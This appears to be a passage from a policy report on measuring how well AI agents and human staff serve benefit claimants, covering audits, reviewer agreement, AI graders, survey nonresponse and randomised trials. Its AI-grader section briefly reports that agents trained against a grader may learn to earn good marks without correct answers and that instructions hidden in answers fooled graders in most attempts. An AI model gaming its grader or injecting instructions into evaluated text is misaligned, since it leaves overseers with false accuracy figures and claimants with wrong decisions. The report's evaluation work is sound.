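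Shi and colleagues also ran each task four times, and no agent succeeded all four times on more than 13.4% of them. If an agent had the same 25.5% chance of success on every task, it would succeed all four times on only 0.4% of them. Agents therefore seem to handle some requests dependably and others almost never, which is a good reason for an agency to record outcomes by type of request.

An agent can reach the right end state but do damage on the way. The benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) checks that the agent has not changed another customer's record, given someone access they shouldn't have, or closed a ticket too early. An agency can copy this check by listing every record its agent changed during a conversation.

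The main weakness of these tests is that the customer isn't real. The simulated customer has clear instructions and no bills due, and the test ends with the conversation, so it can't show whether a payment arrives. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in four countries to play the customer in 18 tau-bench retail tasks, with the older GPT-4o model as the agent. Simulated customers were more polite and asked more questions than the human participants. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's score on the full set of retail tasks from 67% to 76%.

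The agent also did worse for some groups of people. It succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 participants. Newer agents may have narrowed the gap, but phone lines may widen it again, because in *τ-Voice* voice agents completed only 31% to 51% of tasks even with clear audio, compared with 85% for a model working in text.

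## Audits, appeals and surveys as checks on correctness

An outcome record can show that a claimant received £520, but someone has to check the rules to find that she was entitled to £620. Agencies learn about such mistakes from appeals, surveys of the people they served, and audits, in which reviewers check a sample of cases against the rules. The agency chooses which cases to audit, but appeals and survey answers come only from people who take the trouble to appeal or respond, and those people may differ greatly from everyone else.

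### How many cases to audit

If a caseworker or an AI agent gets 20% of decisions wrong and a reviewer checks three random cases a month, as VA reviewers did in Philadelphia, the reviewer will find no errors about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). A caseworker with a 5% error rate will still have at least one error in the sample about one month in seven. Combining a year's checks helps only somewhat. If the reviewer finds seven errors in 36 cases, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 35%.

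A clean sample is weak evidence unless it is large. With 95% confidence, the highest error rate p that is still plausible after n cases without an error is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

and for large samples this gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean cases, the true rate is probably below about 1%. After three clean cases, it could be as high as 63%.

If the reviewers find errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate and n is the number of cases checked. At an error rate of 20%, checking 100 cases gives a margin of about 8 percentage points, 400 cases give 4 and 1,600 give 2. The margin depends hardly at all on how many cases the service handled, so a random sample of 400 gives about the same precision for an AI agent that handled a million requests as for an office that handled 20,000.

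### Oversampling risky cases and weighting back

A simple random sample spends most of the reviewers' time on easy cases. Suppose an AI agent handled 10,000 requests in a month, of which 1,000 were reports of changed earnings like Ruth's and the rest were routine. A random 400 would include only about 40 of the earnings cases. The agency could instead check 200 of each:

| Type of request | Requests | Checked | Errors found | Error rate |
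|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Changed earnings | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 30% |

Dividing the 64 errors by 400 gives 16%, which is far too high because half of the sample comes from a tenth of the requests. To get the rate for the whole service, the agency weights each type by its share of all requests:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%.

The margin of error on this figure is about 1.9 points, slightly smaller than the 2.1 from a simple random sample of 400. For earnings cases, the margin falls from about 14 points to 6. The agency also learns that these cases produce about 300 of its 480 errors.

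Good candidates for oversampling include cases where the agent changed a payment, conversations that ended abruptly, and people the service might treat worse than others. If those people make up 2% of users, as the easily manipulated users did in the experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, a random sample of 400 conversations would include only about eight of them.

Every case still needs some chance of selection, including those that look safe, because weighting can't make up for a group that nobody checked. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report for the body that advises US agencies on procedure, adds that staff may take more care over the cases they expect reviewers to pick and less over the rest. The choice of cases can also look political. In the early 1980s the Social Security Administration targeted reviews at judges who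 approved many claims, and lawsuits and political opposition ended the programme. Its appeals council has since oversampled cases based on their issues and facts, regardless of which judge decided them.

### Who reviews, and what they count as an error

Ho, Marcus and Ray want reviewers who know the work, have their colleagues' respect and can judge independently. These qualities are hard to combine. Reviewers from the division that makes the decisions know the rules best, but they may be checking friends or their own managers' results. Outsiders can judge more independently, but they know less about the work and staff are less likely to accept their findings.

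The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears challenges to the VA's decisions, samples its work well but uses a weak standard for errors. Its lawyers check about 300 random draft decisions a month. In the year to September 2022, they found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer of its two appeals procedures, according to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). The resulting accuracy rate was 91.9%, just short of the Board's 92% goal, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points. But the lawyers count only errors they consider "undebatable", and most of the team has to agree on each one.

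Over roughly the same period, the court that hears appeals from the Board sent back all or part of more than 80% of the cases that reached it. This doesn't prove that the Board was usually wrong, because the court sees only the cases that veterans appeal. Also, about three-quarters of the reasons for sending cases back were that the Board had not explained its decision properly, so a veteran may get the same refusal again with better reasons.

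The Board chose decisions for review at random, which allows a better test. For over 15 years, its reviewers checked 5% of decisions and wrote to the judge about any error before the decision went out. If they were catching errors that mattered, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, and the court should have sent fewer of them back. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) compared reviewed and unreviewed decisions among nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016 and found no appreciable difference in either outcome.

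For much of that time, the Board reported accuracy of 91% to 95%. At 94%, the reviewers would have written to the judge in only about six cases out of 100, so even perfect corrections could have changed few results. The lenient standard kept the accuracy rate high and left the reviewers little to correct. When reviewers found no errors in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court still sent it back nearly three-quarters of the time, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019). David Ames, who used to run the Board's review office, concludes with Handan-Nader and other colleagues in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the Board used the programme to satisfy Congress "with the appearance of accuracy".

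An agency can copy this test cheaply by tracking what later happens to decisions that passed review. If claimants and courts find fault with those decisions as often as with unreviewed ones, the reviewers' standard is too weak.

The Board's figure also describes drafts. Judges decide whether to fix an error, and GAO found that nobody recorded whether they did. Checking drafts lets the agency correct mistakes before they hurt anyone, but to learn what people received, reviewers need a second sample, of decisions already issued. They also need to keep their records. The Board had lost the original error counts for two of the four years GAO examined, and a single official calculated the accuracy rate without anyone checking the calculation.

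### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers do not always agree on what counts as an error. In *Does Peer Review Work?*, Ho (2017) reports a randomised trial with food inspectors in King County, Washington. Half of them spent one day a week for 16 weeks visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague, and the two scored each kitchen separately. Ho and Becky Elias, a manager of the county's inspection programme, write in an article that the paired inspectors disagreed nearly 60% of the time.

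Legal judgments vary too. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, cites a study in which 15 or 16 German markers graded each of 15 exam scripts. The highest and lowest marks for the same script were 6.5 points apart on average, on an 18-point scale. In another study, giving markers a detailed scheme cut the spread from 5.25 points to 2.94. Calculating Ruth's housing benefit has a more definite answer than marking an essay, but deciding whether a veteran's back pain deserves 10% or 20% is closer to marking.

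If two reviewers disagree on 15% of cases, a 5% error rate found in an audit reflects the reviewer's judgment as much as the service's accuracy. An agency can measure this disagreement by having a second person review one in five of the sampled cases without seeing the first verdict, and a third person settle the differences. Exam boards mix scripts with known scores into high-stakes marking to catch markers who have become stricter or more lenient, and an agency could do the same with cases whose right answer it has already established.

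In King County, working in pairs also changed the inspectors' behaviour. Across more than 28,000 inspections, the peer-review group recorded 17% to 19% more violations than the control group. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously cited few, so the differences between inspectors shrank. The county kept the peer reviews. Recording more violations does not necessarily make inspections more accurate, but the greater consistency is useful for any agency that relies on reviewers.

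Large gaps between decision-makers' approval rates can show error without a review. In one Social Security hearing office, one judge granted 89% of claims and another 19%, though both drew from the same population of claimants. If their claims were alike and each had one right answer, the judges' average error rate must have been at least 35%. This holds whatever the right approval rate is, because its distances from 19% and 89% add up to at least 70 points. The gap doesn't show which judge made more mistakes, so an audit still has to look at both.

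### How well AI graders agree with experts

Reading 400 files takes weeks, and a language model can mark a million conversations in a day or so. Such a grader gets the conversation, the case file and the rules, and decides whether the agent's answer was right. Studies comparing these graders with people have had very mixed results:

- *HealthAdminBench* (2026) tested AI agents on healthcare administration, which resembles benefits work. Human reviewers agreed with each other on 93.3% of the steps they checked, and with the AI grader on 93.3% of their verdicts.
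- Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, found 13 studies that reported agreement with experts. It ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.
- *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested an assistant that answers students' policy questions. The grader gave its answers an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, and human raters gave 1.24. Their agreement on individual answers was only slightly better than chance.
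- In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the grader was too harsh. It marked 62.1% of a model's answers to legal questions as correct, while people accepted 72.0%.

AI graders seem to do best when the question is narrow, such as whether the agent submitted the right form. Nagl concludes that a checklist written for the particular task does the most to make a grader agree with people. But even detailed criteria don't always work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave GPT-4o the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis for a Polish exam that qualifies people to judge procurement disputes. GPT-4o gave AI-written rulings 85 to 90 points out of 100. The official committee had given the same rulings failing scores of 8 to 37, according to Nagl.

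High agreement can also depend on which experts the grader is compared with. Li and colleagues describe a grader that matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time. They also warn that a grader and an agent built on models from the same family may share blind spots, so the grader may pass the mistakes the agent tends to make.

*BenGER* (2026), a test on German legal problems, gives agencies reason to be especially careful about using AI to grade answers written by AI. The AI grader's marks averaged almost the same as those of human reviewers, who disagreed widely among themselves. In a stricter test of whether the grader could replace an expert, it passed on solutions written by people but failed on those written by AI, which are the ones an agency would want it to mark. There were too few reviewers to settle the matter.

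### Correcting the grader with a human sample

An agency can use a biased grader safely if staff also mark a random sample. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proved that its margins of error hold without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. In the form given by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate of the true share of correct answers is

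estimate = λG + (H − λGₛ).

Here G is the share of unchecked conversations that the grader marks correct. In the checked sample, H is the share that staff mark correct and Gₛ is the share that the grader marks correct. The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the grader.

Suppose the grader marks 10,000 conversations, and staff and the grader both mark another 400 chosen at random. The grader passes 83% of the 10,000 and 85% of the 400, but staff pass only 75% of the 400. With λ = 1, the estimate is

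83% + (75% − 85%) = 73%.

The grader scores ten points too high, so the agency subtracts ten points from the grader's score. The result is two points below the staff's own figure because the 400 cases appear, from the grader's marks, to have been slightly easier than the rest.

The gain depends on how often the grader and staff agree. The table uses the same sample sizes and assumes that staff pass 75% of the 400. The staff marks alone have a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points.

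| Grader agrees with staff on | Margin with λ = 1 | Best λ | Margin with best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of cases | 2.3 points | 0.87 | 2.3 points |
| 84% of cases | 3.9 points | 0.62 | 3.6 points |
| 70% of cases | 5.3 points | 0.09 | 4.2 points |

With the first grader, 400 human checks are equivalent to about 1,400 without it. With the second, whose agreement is close to the median in healthcare, they are equivalent to only about 550. With the third, setting λ = 1 makes the estimate worse than ignoring the grader. *PPI++* (2023) fixed this weakness of the original method by choosing λ from the data.

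Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that this correction goes wrong if the checked sample and the rest of the conversations have different shares of correct answers, which can easily happen if an agency reuses last year's checks. In *Beyond Case Law*, for example, the grader accepted 85% of the right answers and 3.2% of the wrong ones, so it scored the model 9.9 points too low. If the model's true accuracy then fell from 72% to 50%, the same grader would mark 44.1% of its answers as correct. Adding the old 9.9 points would give 54%, which understates the fall.

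Lee and colleagues prefer a correction that uses the grader's two error rates:

true share = (share marked correct − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted).

In the example this is (44.1 − 3.2)/(85 − 3.2) = 50%, the right answer. This calculation works as long as the grader treats right and wrong answers as it did before, and it may not if the agent starts making a new kind of mistake. Drawing a fresh random sample every month avoids the problem under either method.

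With either method, a grader may not be worth using. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on a benchmark in which people choose the better of two chatbot answers. With their correction, none gave a more precise result than having people spend the same effort reading answers directly. On an easier benchmark, a grader did help.

Even a mediocre grader can help an agency choose which conversations to check. The agency can check a larger share of the conversations the grader marks as wrong, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. But it shouldn't train its AI agent on the grader's marks and then use the same grader to judge it, because the agent may learn to get good marks without giving correct answers. Nagl reports that instructions hidden in an answer fooled graders in 56.9% of attempts on average, even though the graders used a checklist.

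### What overturn rates leave out

The overturn rate is the share of appeals that succeed. It covers only the decisions that people appeal, though many people read it as a measure of how often the original decisions are wrong. For example, suppose two offices each refuse 1,000 claims and get 200 of the refusals wrong. Office A is next to a free advice centre, where staff help people with a good case to appeal. Office B has no advice centre nearby. For simplicity, this example assumes that the tribunal always reaches the right answer.

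| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 100 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Correctly refused people who appeal | 80 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| Appeals | 180 | 100 |
| Overturn rate | 56% | 20% |
| Successful appeals per 1,000 refusals | 100 | 20 |

Both offices make the same number of mistakes, but office A looks far worse on either figure. If the advice centre also persuaded people with weak cases not to appeal, and only 16 of them still did, office A's overturn rate would rise to 86%. An agency that rewarded a low overturn rate would give its offices a reason to make appeals harder.

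People who don't appeal are not a random group. According to Ho, Marcus and Ray, many have no representative or can't afford to go on, and a detained immigrant's chance of appealing depends on the detention as well as on the quality of the decision. They also cite research on the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which found that errors were about as common in decisions that veterans had not appealed as in all decisions, so at least there, the lack of an appeal was no sign that the decision was right.

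Appeals also arrive late, since a court may rule years after the decision, when the rules and staff have changed. By the early 2000s the Social Security Administration had learned that its judges' cases kept being sent back for much the same reasons and that this had done little to change how the judges worked.

To correct for selection, an agency can audit the refusals that nobody appealed. If reviewers checked 200 of the 900 in office B, they would expect to find about 40 wrong, which implies about 180 among all 900. Adding the 20 successful appeals gives 200 wrong refusals out of 1,000, which is the true number. Appeals are still useful for targeting audits, because reviewers can oversample any office or type of claim that suddenly produces many successful appeals.

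### Surveys that few people answer

Suppose one person in ten answers a survey, and 87% of them say the agency resolved their issue, the same share as in Social Security's survey of callers who reached staff. If r is the share who answer and s is the share of those who say yes, the true share for everyone the agency asked lies between

r × s and r × s + (1 − r).

With r = 0.1 and s = 0.87, the share of people whose problem was resolved could be anywhere from 8.7% to 98.7%. At the lower end, everyone who didn't reply had an unresolved problem, and at the upper end, none of them did. Both extremes are implausible, but the survey answers don't rule them out. The agency gets 87% only by assuming that problems were resolved at the same rate for the 90% who didn't reply as for those who did. Angry people may be more likely to reply, or people who got nowhere may have lost interest, and the survey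 can't show which effect is stronger.

Sending the survey to more people doesn't narrow this range, because its width is the share who don't answer. Reminders that doubled the response rate would still leave a range of 80 points. It is much more effective to pick a small random group of the people who didn't answer and try hard to reach them, by phone, by letter and at different times of day.

Out of 10,000 people, say 1,000 answered, 870 of them with yes. Staff choose 300 of the other 9,000 and manage to reach 240, of whom 144 say the agency resolved their issue. That is 60%, so if the 240 are typical of all who were silent, the share for everyone is

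(870 + 0.6 × 9,000) / 10,000 = 62.7%,

well below 87%. Without that assumption, the 60 people whom staff couldn't reach might all have said yes or all no. The share among the silent is then between 48% and 68%, and the share for everyone between 52% and 70%. Sampling error adds about five points at each end. With 300 people to chase, the agency has cut a 90-point range to fewer than 30 points.

A survey at the end of a chat misses people who give up before reaching it. If the agency asks for contact details at the start, as the Taxpayer Advocate Service suggested to the IRS, it can send the survey a few days later to everyone who provided them, however the chat ended. The delay also gives people time to see whether a payment arrived.

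Even a complete survey measures only what people believe about the result. Ho, Marcus and Ray warn that judging decisions by customer surveys may lead staff to favour outcomes that claimants like. Factual questions, such as "How much did you receive this month?", reduce this problem because reviewers can check the answers against the rules.

Reviewers can also check the files of all 300 people in the follow-up group, including the 60 whom staff never reached, because an audit doesn't require people to respond. The phone calls provide information missing from the files, such as a second job that Ruth mentioned to the AI agent but nobody recorded.

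## Comparing an AI agent with the service it replaces

An audit might find that an AI agent answers 70% of requests correctly. To judge that figure, the agency has to know what would have happened to the same people without the agent. Some would have reached a staff member and got a better answer, and others would have hung up while waiting and got no answer.

### Why before-and-after figures mislead

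Suppose a benefits office gets 200 requests a day, 120 easy and 80 hard. Staff settle 90% of the easy ones correctly and 60% of the hard ones. An AI agent then takes 100 of the easy requests and gets 85% of them right. Staff handle the rest, with the same accuracy on each kind as before.

| | Requests | Settled correctly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 100 easy | 85 | 85% |
| Staff, after the change | 20 easy, 80 hard | 66 | 66% |
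| Whole office, before | 120 easy, 80 hard | 156 | 78% |
| Whole office, after | 120 easy, 80 hard | 151 | 75.5% |

The agent looks better than the staff because the share of requests it settles is 19 percentage points higher, but the staff would have settled 90 of the 100 requests the agent handled, and the office now helps five fewer people a day.

Demand for the service also changes. Calls to a tax office peak before a deadline, so an agent launched the week after will seem to have reduced them. An agent that works at night may attract people who would never have called. People who give up on getting help disappear from the figures, so the fall in calls looks like a success.

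The UK Treasury's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, describes a hypothetical evaluation in which a department replaces an old chatbot with an AI one. The evaluators compare user satisfaction and calls to the help centre before and after the change. They allow for a website overhaul two months earlier, and separate tests cover the accuracy of the answers. The weakness is that a fall in calls could mean people found what they needed, gave up or believed a wrong answer.

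In a trial at Colorado's unemployment benefit office, comparing an AI tool with past work would have given the wrong result. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial of the tool, which drafts follow-up questions for claimants and their former employers. Eight staff worked on old claims, using the tool in some weeks but not others. Reviewers then compared sets of questions without knowing who or what had written them.

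The reviewers preferred the tool's unedited drafts to the questions the office had originally sent, by 54% to 31%. But they also preferred the questions staff wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. They saw no clear difference between staff's work with and without the tool, and the tool saved an average of four seconds. All eight staff still rated it useful, and half believed it saved time.

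Magesh and colleagues suggest that the eight may have been unusually skilled, that they had no backlog, or that they took more care because they knew they were in a trial. The researchers expect the tool to help when caseloads are heavy, but the trial did not test this.

### Assigning people when they ask for help

In a fair comparison, the system randomly assigns each person to the staff line or the agent first when they ring or open the chat, and records the assignment before anyone answers. The agency then follows both groups and counts everyone in the group they started in, including people who hang up or insist on a human. If the agent passes someone to staff who solve the problem, that counts as a success for the agent-first group, because the new service would include such handoffs.

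Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat comparison. Counting only the people who stayed with the agent would leave out those it frustrated.

*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) used this method for 2,000 refugee cases in Switzerland. For half of the cases, software recommended cantons (regions) to give the whole group the best predicted job prospects. For the other half, it drew a canton at random under the same quotas. Officials made the final decision without knowing which kind of recommendation they had. When every case was analysed by its assigned group, whether or not officials followed the recommendation, the software raised the share of months in work over three years by 2.19 percentage points, from 22.3%. The 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 4.33 points, so the gain could be very small.

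Officials did not always follow the recommendation. Assignment raised the chance of placement in the software's chosen canton by 88 points, so the effect on people whose placement it changed was about

2.19 / 0.88 = 2.49 points.

The smaller number is the one an agency needs when deciding whether to adopt the software, since officials would go on overruling it sometimes.

The Treasury recommends considering a randomised trial first, and notes that digital services make one easier because the agency controls who gets access. An agency can randomise who gets access, when they get it, or, if everyone has access, who is encouraged to use it. A staggered rollout suits an agency that already plans to launch office by office. Suppose correct resolution rises from 60% to 68% in the offices that get the agent in March, and from 61% to 66% over the same months in those still waiting. The agent's effect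 is then about 8 − 5 = 3 percentage points. Gruber and colleagues had no such comparison group when they studied the four-hour target.

Assigning individuals to the agent or the existing service can understate the agent's benefit when both groups share the same staff. If the agent takes half the calls, the queue shortens for the other half as well. Assigning whole offices avoids this, but it takes many offices to get a precise answer.

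Random assignment doesn't protect against a bad denominator either. In another invented example in the Treasury's guidance, grant officers with an AI fraud checker reject 10% of about 20,000 applications, and officers without it reject 5% of a similar number. Appeals overturn the same share of rejections in both groups, and the evaluators take this as a sign that the extra rejections did not hit more legitimate applicants. But if that share is 4%, appeals overturn 80 rejections with the checker and 40 without it. Dividing by all applications would have shown that wrongful rejections were twice as common with the checker.

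### Staff line against agent

Suppose an agency randomly assigns 1,000 people to its staff line and another 1,000 to an AI agent, and checks the answers by audit.

| | Staff line | Agent first |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Got an answer | 700 | 980 |
| Got a correct answer | 630 | 686 |
| Got a wrong answer | 70 | 294 |
| Got no answer | 300 | 20 |
| Correct, as a share of answers | 90% | 70% |
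| Correct, as a share of people assigned | 63% | 68.6% |

Staff answers are much more likely to be correct, but the agent helps 56 more people because it answers nearly everyone. It also gives 224 more wrong answers. Whether the agent is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

Let the harm of getting no answer be 1, and the harm of a wrong answer be h. The total harm is 300 + 70h on the staff line and 20 + 294h with the agent. The agent is better if

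20 + 294h < 300 + 70h,

which gives 224h < 280, or h < 1.25. If a wrong answer does more than 1.25 times the harm of no answer, the staff line is better, even though it helps fewer people.

The limit depends heavily on accuracy. If the agent were right 80% of the time, it would give 196 wrong answers and the limit would rise to 2.2. If it matched the staff's accuracy of 90%, the limit would be 10.

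The comparison also depends on the alternative. If the agency could spend the agent's budget on more staff, so that 850 people got through, the staff would give 765 correct answers and 85 wrong ones. The agent would then be better only if a wrong answer did less than about 60% of the harm of no answer, which seems implausible for most requests.

### How much worse is a wrong answer?

The ratio of the harm from a wrong answer to the harm from no answer differs between requests. Ruth is due another £220 a month, or about £51 a week. If nobody answers and she gets through a week later, she is £51 short until the arrears arrive. If the agent wrongly tells her that her shorter hours make no difference, and she believes it for six months, she goes without £1,320. On money alone, the ratio is about 26. For someone with an appeal due tomorrow, either no answer or a wrong date may mean losing the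 appeal, so the ratio is close to 1.

People tend to act on what an AI system tells them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK, 75% of those who discussed a problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes later said they had followed its advice. The problems concerned health, careers or relationships, but there is little reason to think people would be more sceptical of an official chatbot.

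An agency can use its outcome records to estimate part of the ratio between the harm of a wrong answer and the harm of no answer. If people who got no answer received the right payment five weeks late on average, and people who got a wrong one received it 15 weeks late, the ratio for delay is 3. With complete records, the agency could skip the ratio and compare the total weeks of delay under the AI agent and under the service it replaces. Someone would still need to judge how much weight to give harms such as an eviction or a missed cancer referral.

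Neither the supplier nor the manager whose budget shrinks should make that judgment, since both gain from a low ratio. Claimants' organisations and the front-line staff who deal with the consequences know the most about the harm, and the minister or senior official who answers for the service should approve the number. They should settle it before seeing the results, and publish it. They only need to agree on whether it is above or below the limit, not on an exact value.

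The agency can also set a ratio for each type of request and let the agent handle only the types where, at that ratio, it does better than the existing service. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests that benefits caseworkers perhaps should not use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as eligibility.

### When a quick figure can stand in for a slow outcome

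An agency may not want to wait a year to learn whether an agent's users kept their homes. It can use a quicker measure instead, such as whether users came back within 14 days, but only under strict conditions.

The statistician Ross Prentice set out the main one in 1989. Once you know the quick figure, knowing which service a person used should tell you nothing more about their outcome. In symbols,

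A ⊥ Y | S, X,

where A is the service, Y the slow outcome, S the quick figure and X what the agency knew about the person beforehand. The whole effect of the service on the outcome has to pass through the quick figure.

An invented example shows how an AI agent can change the relationship between a quick measure, whether people come back within 14 days, and correct resolution. On the staff line, 70% of people don't come back, and 90% of those have the right result. Of the 30% who do come back, 20% had the right result all along, so correct resolution is 63% + 6% = 69%. With the agent, 80% don't come back. If the staff line's rates of correct results still held, correct resolution would be 72% + 4% = 76%. But the agent's wrong answers are more convincing, and only 75% of those who don't come back have the right result, so correct resolution is actually 60% + 4% = 64%. The 14-day measure predicts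 a gain of seven points, but correct resolution falls by five. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains this reversal, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

Athey and colleagues proposed combining many quick figures into a "surrogate index", since several together are more likely to capture the whole effect. For a benefits office, it would work like this:

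1. Take past cases whose outcomes are known, and fit a model that predicts the outcome from several early signs, such as return visits, an audit verdict and whether the first payment matched the claim.
2. Run a trial of the agent and collect the same early signs for everyone assigned.
3. Use the model to predict each person's outcome, and compare the average prediction in the two groups.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method: the trial assigns people fairly, the early signs together meet Prentice's condition, and the link between early signs and outcomes is the same in the trial as in the past cases. An agent that makes a new kind of mistake violates the third assumption.

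Companies have checked the index against real outcomes. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared its estimates with the revenue customers brought in over 18 months, and after the first month of data the two were indistinguishable. Targeting customers based only on their first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the existing policy. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) applied the index to 200 past experiments at Netflix and concluded that faster testing was probably worth the loss of reliability. Wrong decisions about Netflix's website do less harm than a benefits office's wrong decisions about rent.

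An agency can run the same check on its own past changes, such as a reworded letter or longer opening hours, by working out how each one affected the quick figure and the six-month outcome. Suppose the quick figure improved after ten changes. If the outcome also improved after nine of them, the figure is a reasonable guide, but if it improved after only five, the figure predicts the outcome no better than chance. Few agencies have 200 experiments, and their past changes may not have involved an AI agent, so staff should still follow a random group of the agent's users through to the six-month outcome.

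Early results can also miss a real benefit. In the Swiss trial, employment in the two groups was almost the same for the first year. After three years, someone was in work in 47.7% of the comparison cases, and the software had raised that share by 5.2 percentage points. An agency that stopped measuring at 12 months would have dropped a useful tool. In the UK trial of personal advice, early results would have shown a harm that didn't last, because talking to the AI lowered people's well-being only for a while.

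### What trials of AI assistance have found

The best-known study of AI help for support staff, by the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, used a staggered rollout at a company with 5,179 support staff (*Empowering Business Transformation*, 2023). Staff with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues an hour (*An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2023), which cuts staff time per resolved issue by about 12%. Less-skilled staff gained most. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) summarise the published version as finding little average change in customer satisfaction or the share of issues resolved.

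Ni and colleagues found something similar in a randomised trial with 5,940 fairly new support staff at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Access to AI suggestions made chats 1.1% shorter and raised ratings by 0.04 points out of 5. It made no significant difference to the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, which averaged 38%. But among the top fifth of staff, ratings fell and customers came back more often. These staff seem to have spent more time away from each chat while handling several at once.

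A second Alibaba trial tested an AI agent that ran the conversation itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 647 workers, of whom 302, chosen at random, supervised the agent on simple chats and handled the rest themselves. The company labelled chats as suitable for the agent in both groups, so the researchers could compare the same kind of chat with and without it. On suitable chats, the agent shortened chats by 16.8% and lowered ratings by 0.41 points, with no significant change in repeat contacts within seven days. On the other chats, the supervising workers got slightly better ratings than the comparison group, probably because they could give those chats more attention.

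The agent finished 35% of its chats without human help. Those were 65% shorter than similar chats with staff, and customers came back about as often but rated them 0.86 points lower. Chats that the software passed to staff only after the customer had become frustrated went worst:

| Who stepped in | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 35% | −65% | No clear change | −0.86 |
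| Staff, on their own judgment | 12% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Staff, after the software found a technical problem | 44% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Staff, after the software detected frustration | 9% | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |

Chats were not randomly assigned to the rows, so the researchers matched each one with a similar chat in the comparison group. Matching can't fully correct for customers who would have been difficult anyway. The trial also ran in August 2024, and agents have improved a great deal since. Its measures will probably still conflict after the figures are out of date. A manager who looked only at duration would have expanded the agent, while one who looked only at ratings would have withdrawn it. Duration, ratings and repeat contact would all miss wrong answers that customers believed.

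Gosciak and colleagues measured correct answers directly, in a randomised trial with 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities who help people get food assistance. Each answered 45 difficult questions about the rules. Those without AI got 49% right. Others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers controlled how many of the suggestions were correct. Suggestions that were 96% to 100% accurate raised the caseworkers' score by 27 percentage points, to 76%. The caseworkers' opinions of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its actual accuracy.

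For 35 questions, some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, so we can work out how accurate a chatbot has to be before it helps. The last column is the accuracy at which the gains from right suggestions equal the losses from wrong ones.

| Questions | Correct without AI | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
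| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

A mediocre chatbot can improve caseworkers' answers to hard questions but worsen their answers to easy ones, which they are more likely to get right without it. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the 81% is a rough estimate. The real chatbot behind the study got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right, but only 76% on a subset of questions that it had to answer in its own words. The trial measured answers to test questions, not whether clients received food assistance. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that about 65% of caseworkers with access used that chatbot during a 14-week pilot, and that use declined over time. Counting everyone with access would therefore give a smaller effect than the trial, in which everyone in the AI group saw a suggestion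 every time.

Trials in health have tested AI directly with the public, using different kinds of measures. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered three chatbots to 5,960 US adults with an upcoming doctor's appointment. Users of the two chatbots designed for visit preparation more often felt prepared, and clinicians rated their conversations as more comprehensive, but the survey came straight after the chat, before the appointment. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) followed patients further and found that those with access to a health chatbot got fewer prescriptions and more tests. The researchers could not rule out that some of the prescriptions patients didn't get would have been appropriate, or that the extra tests were poor value.

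In a British trial, the Centre for Homelessness Impact is testing whether a housing-advice chatbot reduces the number of people who are owed a legal duty by councils because they are homeless or about to be. This outcome matters to the people using the service. By contrast, DWP's evaluation of Microsoft's Copilot for its own staff relied on what users reported, with no random allocation of licences and no measurements from before the trial. Staff in Colorado also thought well of their tool.

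### Differences between groups

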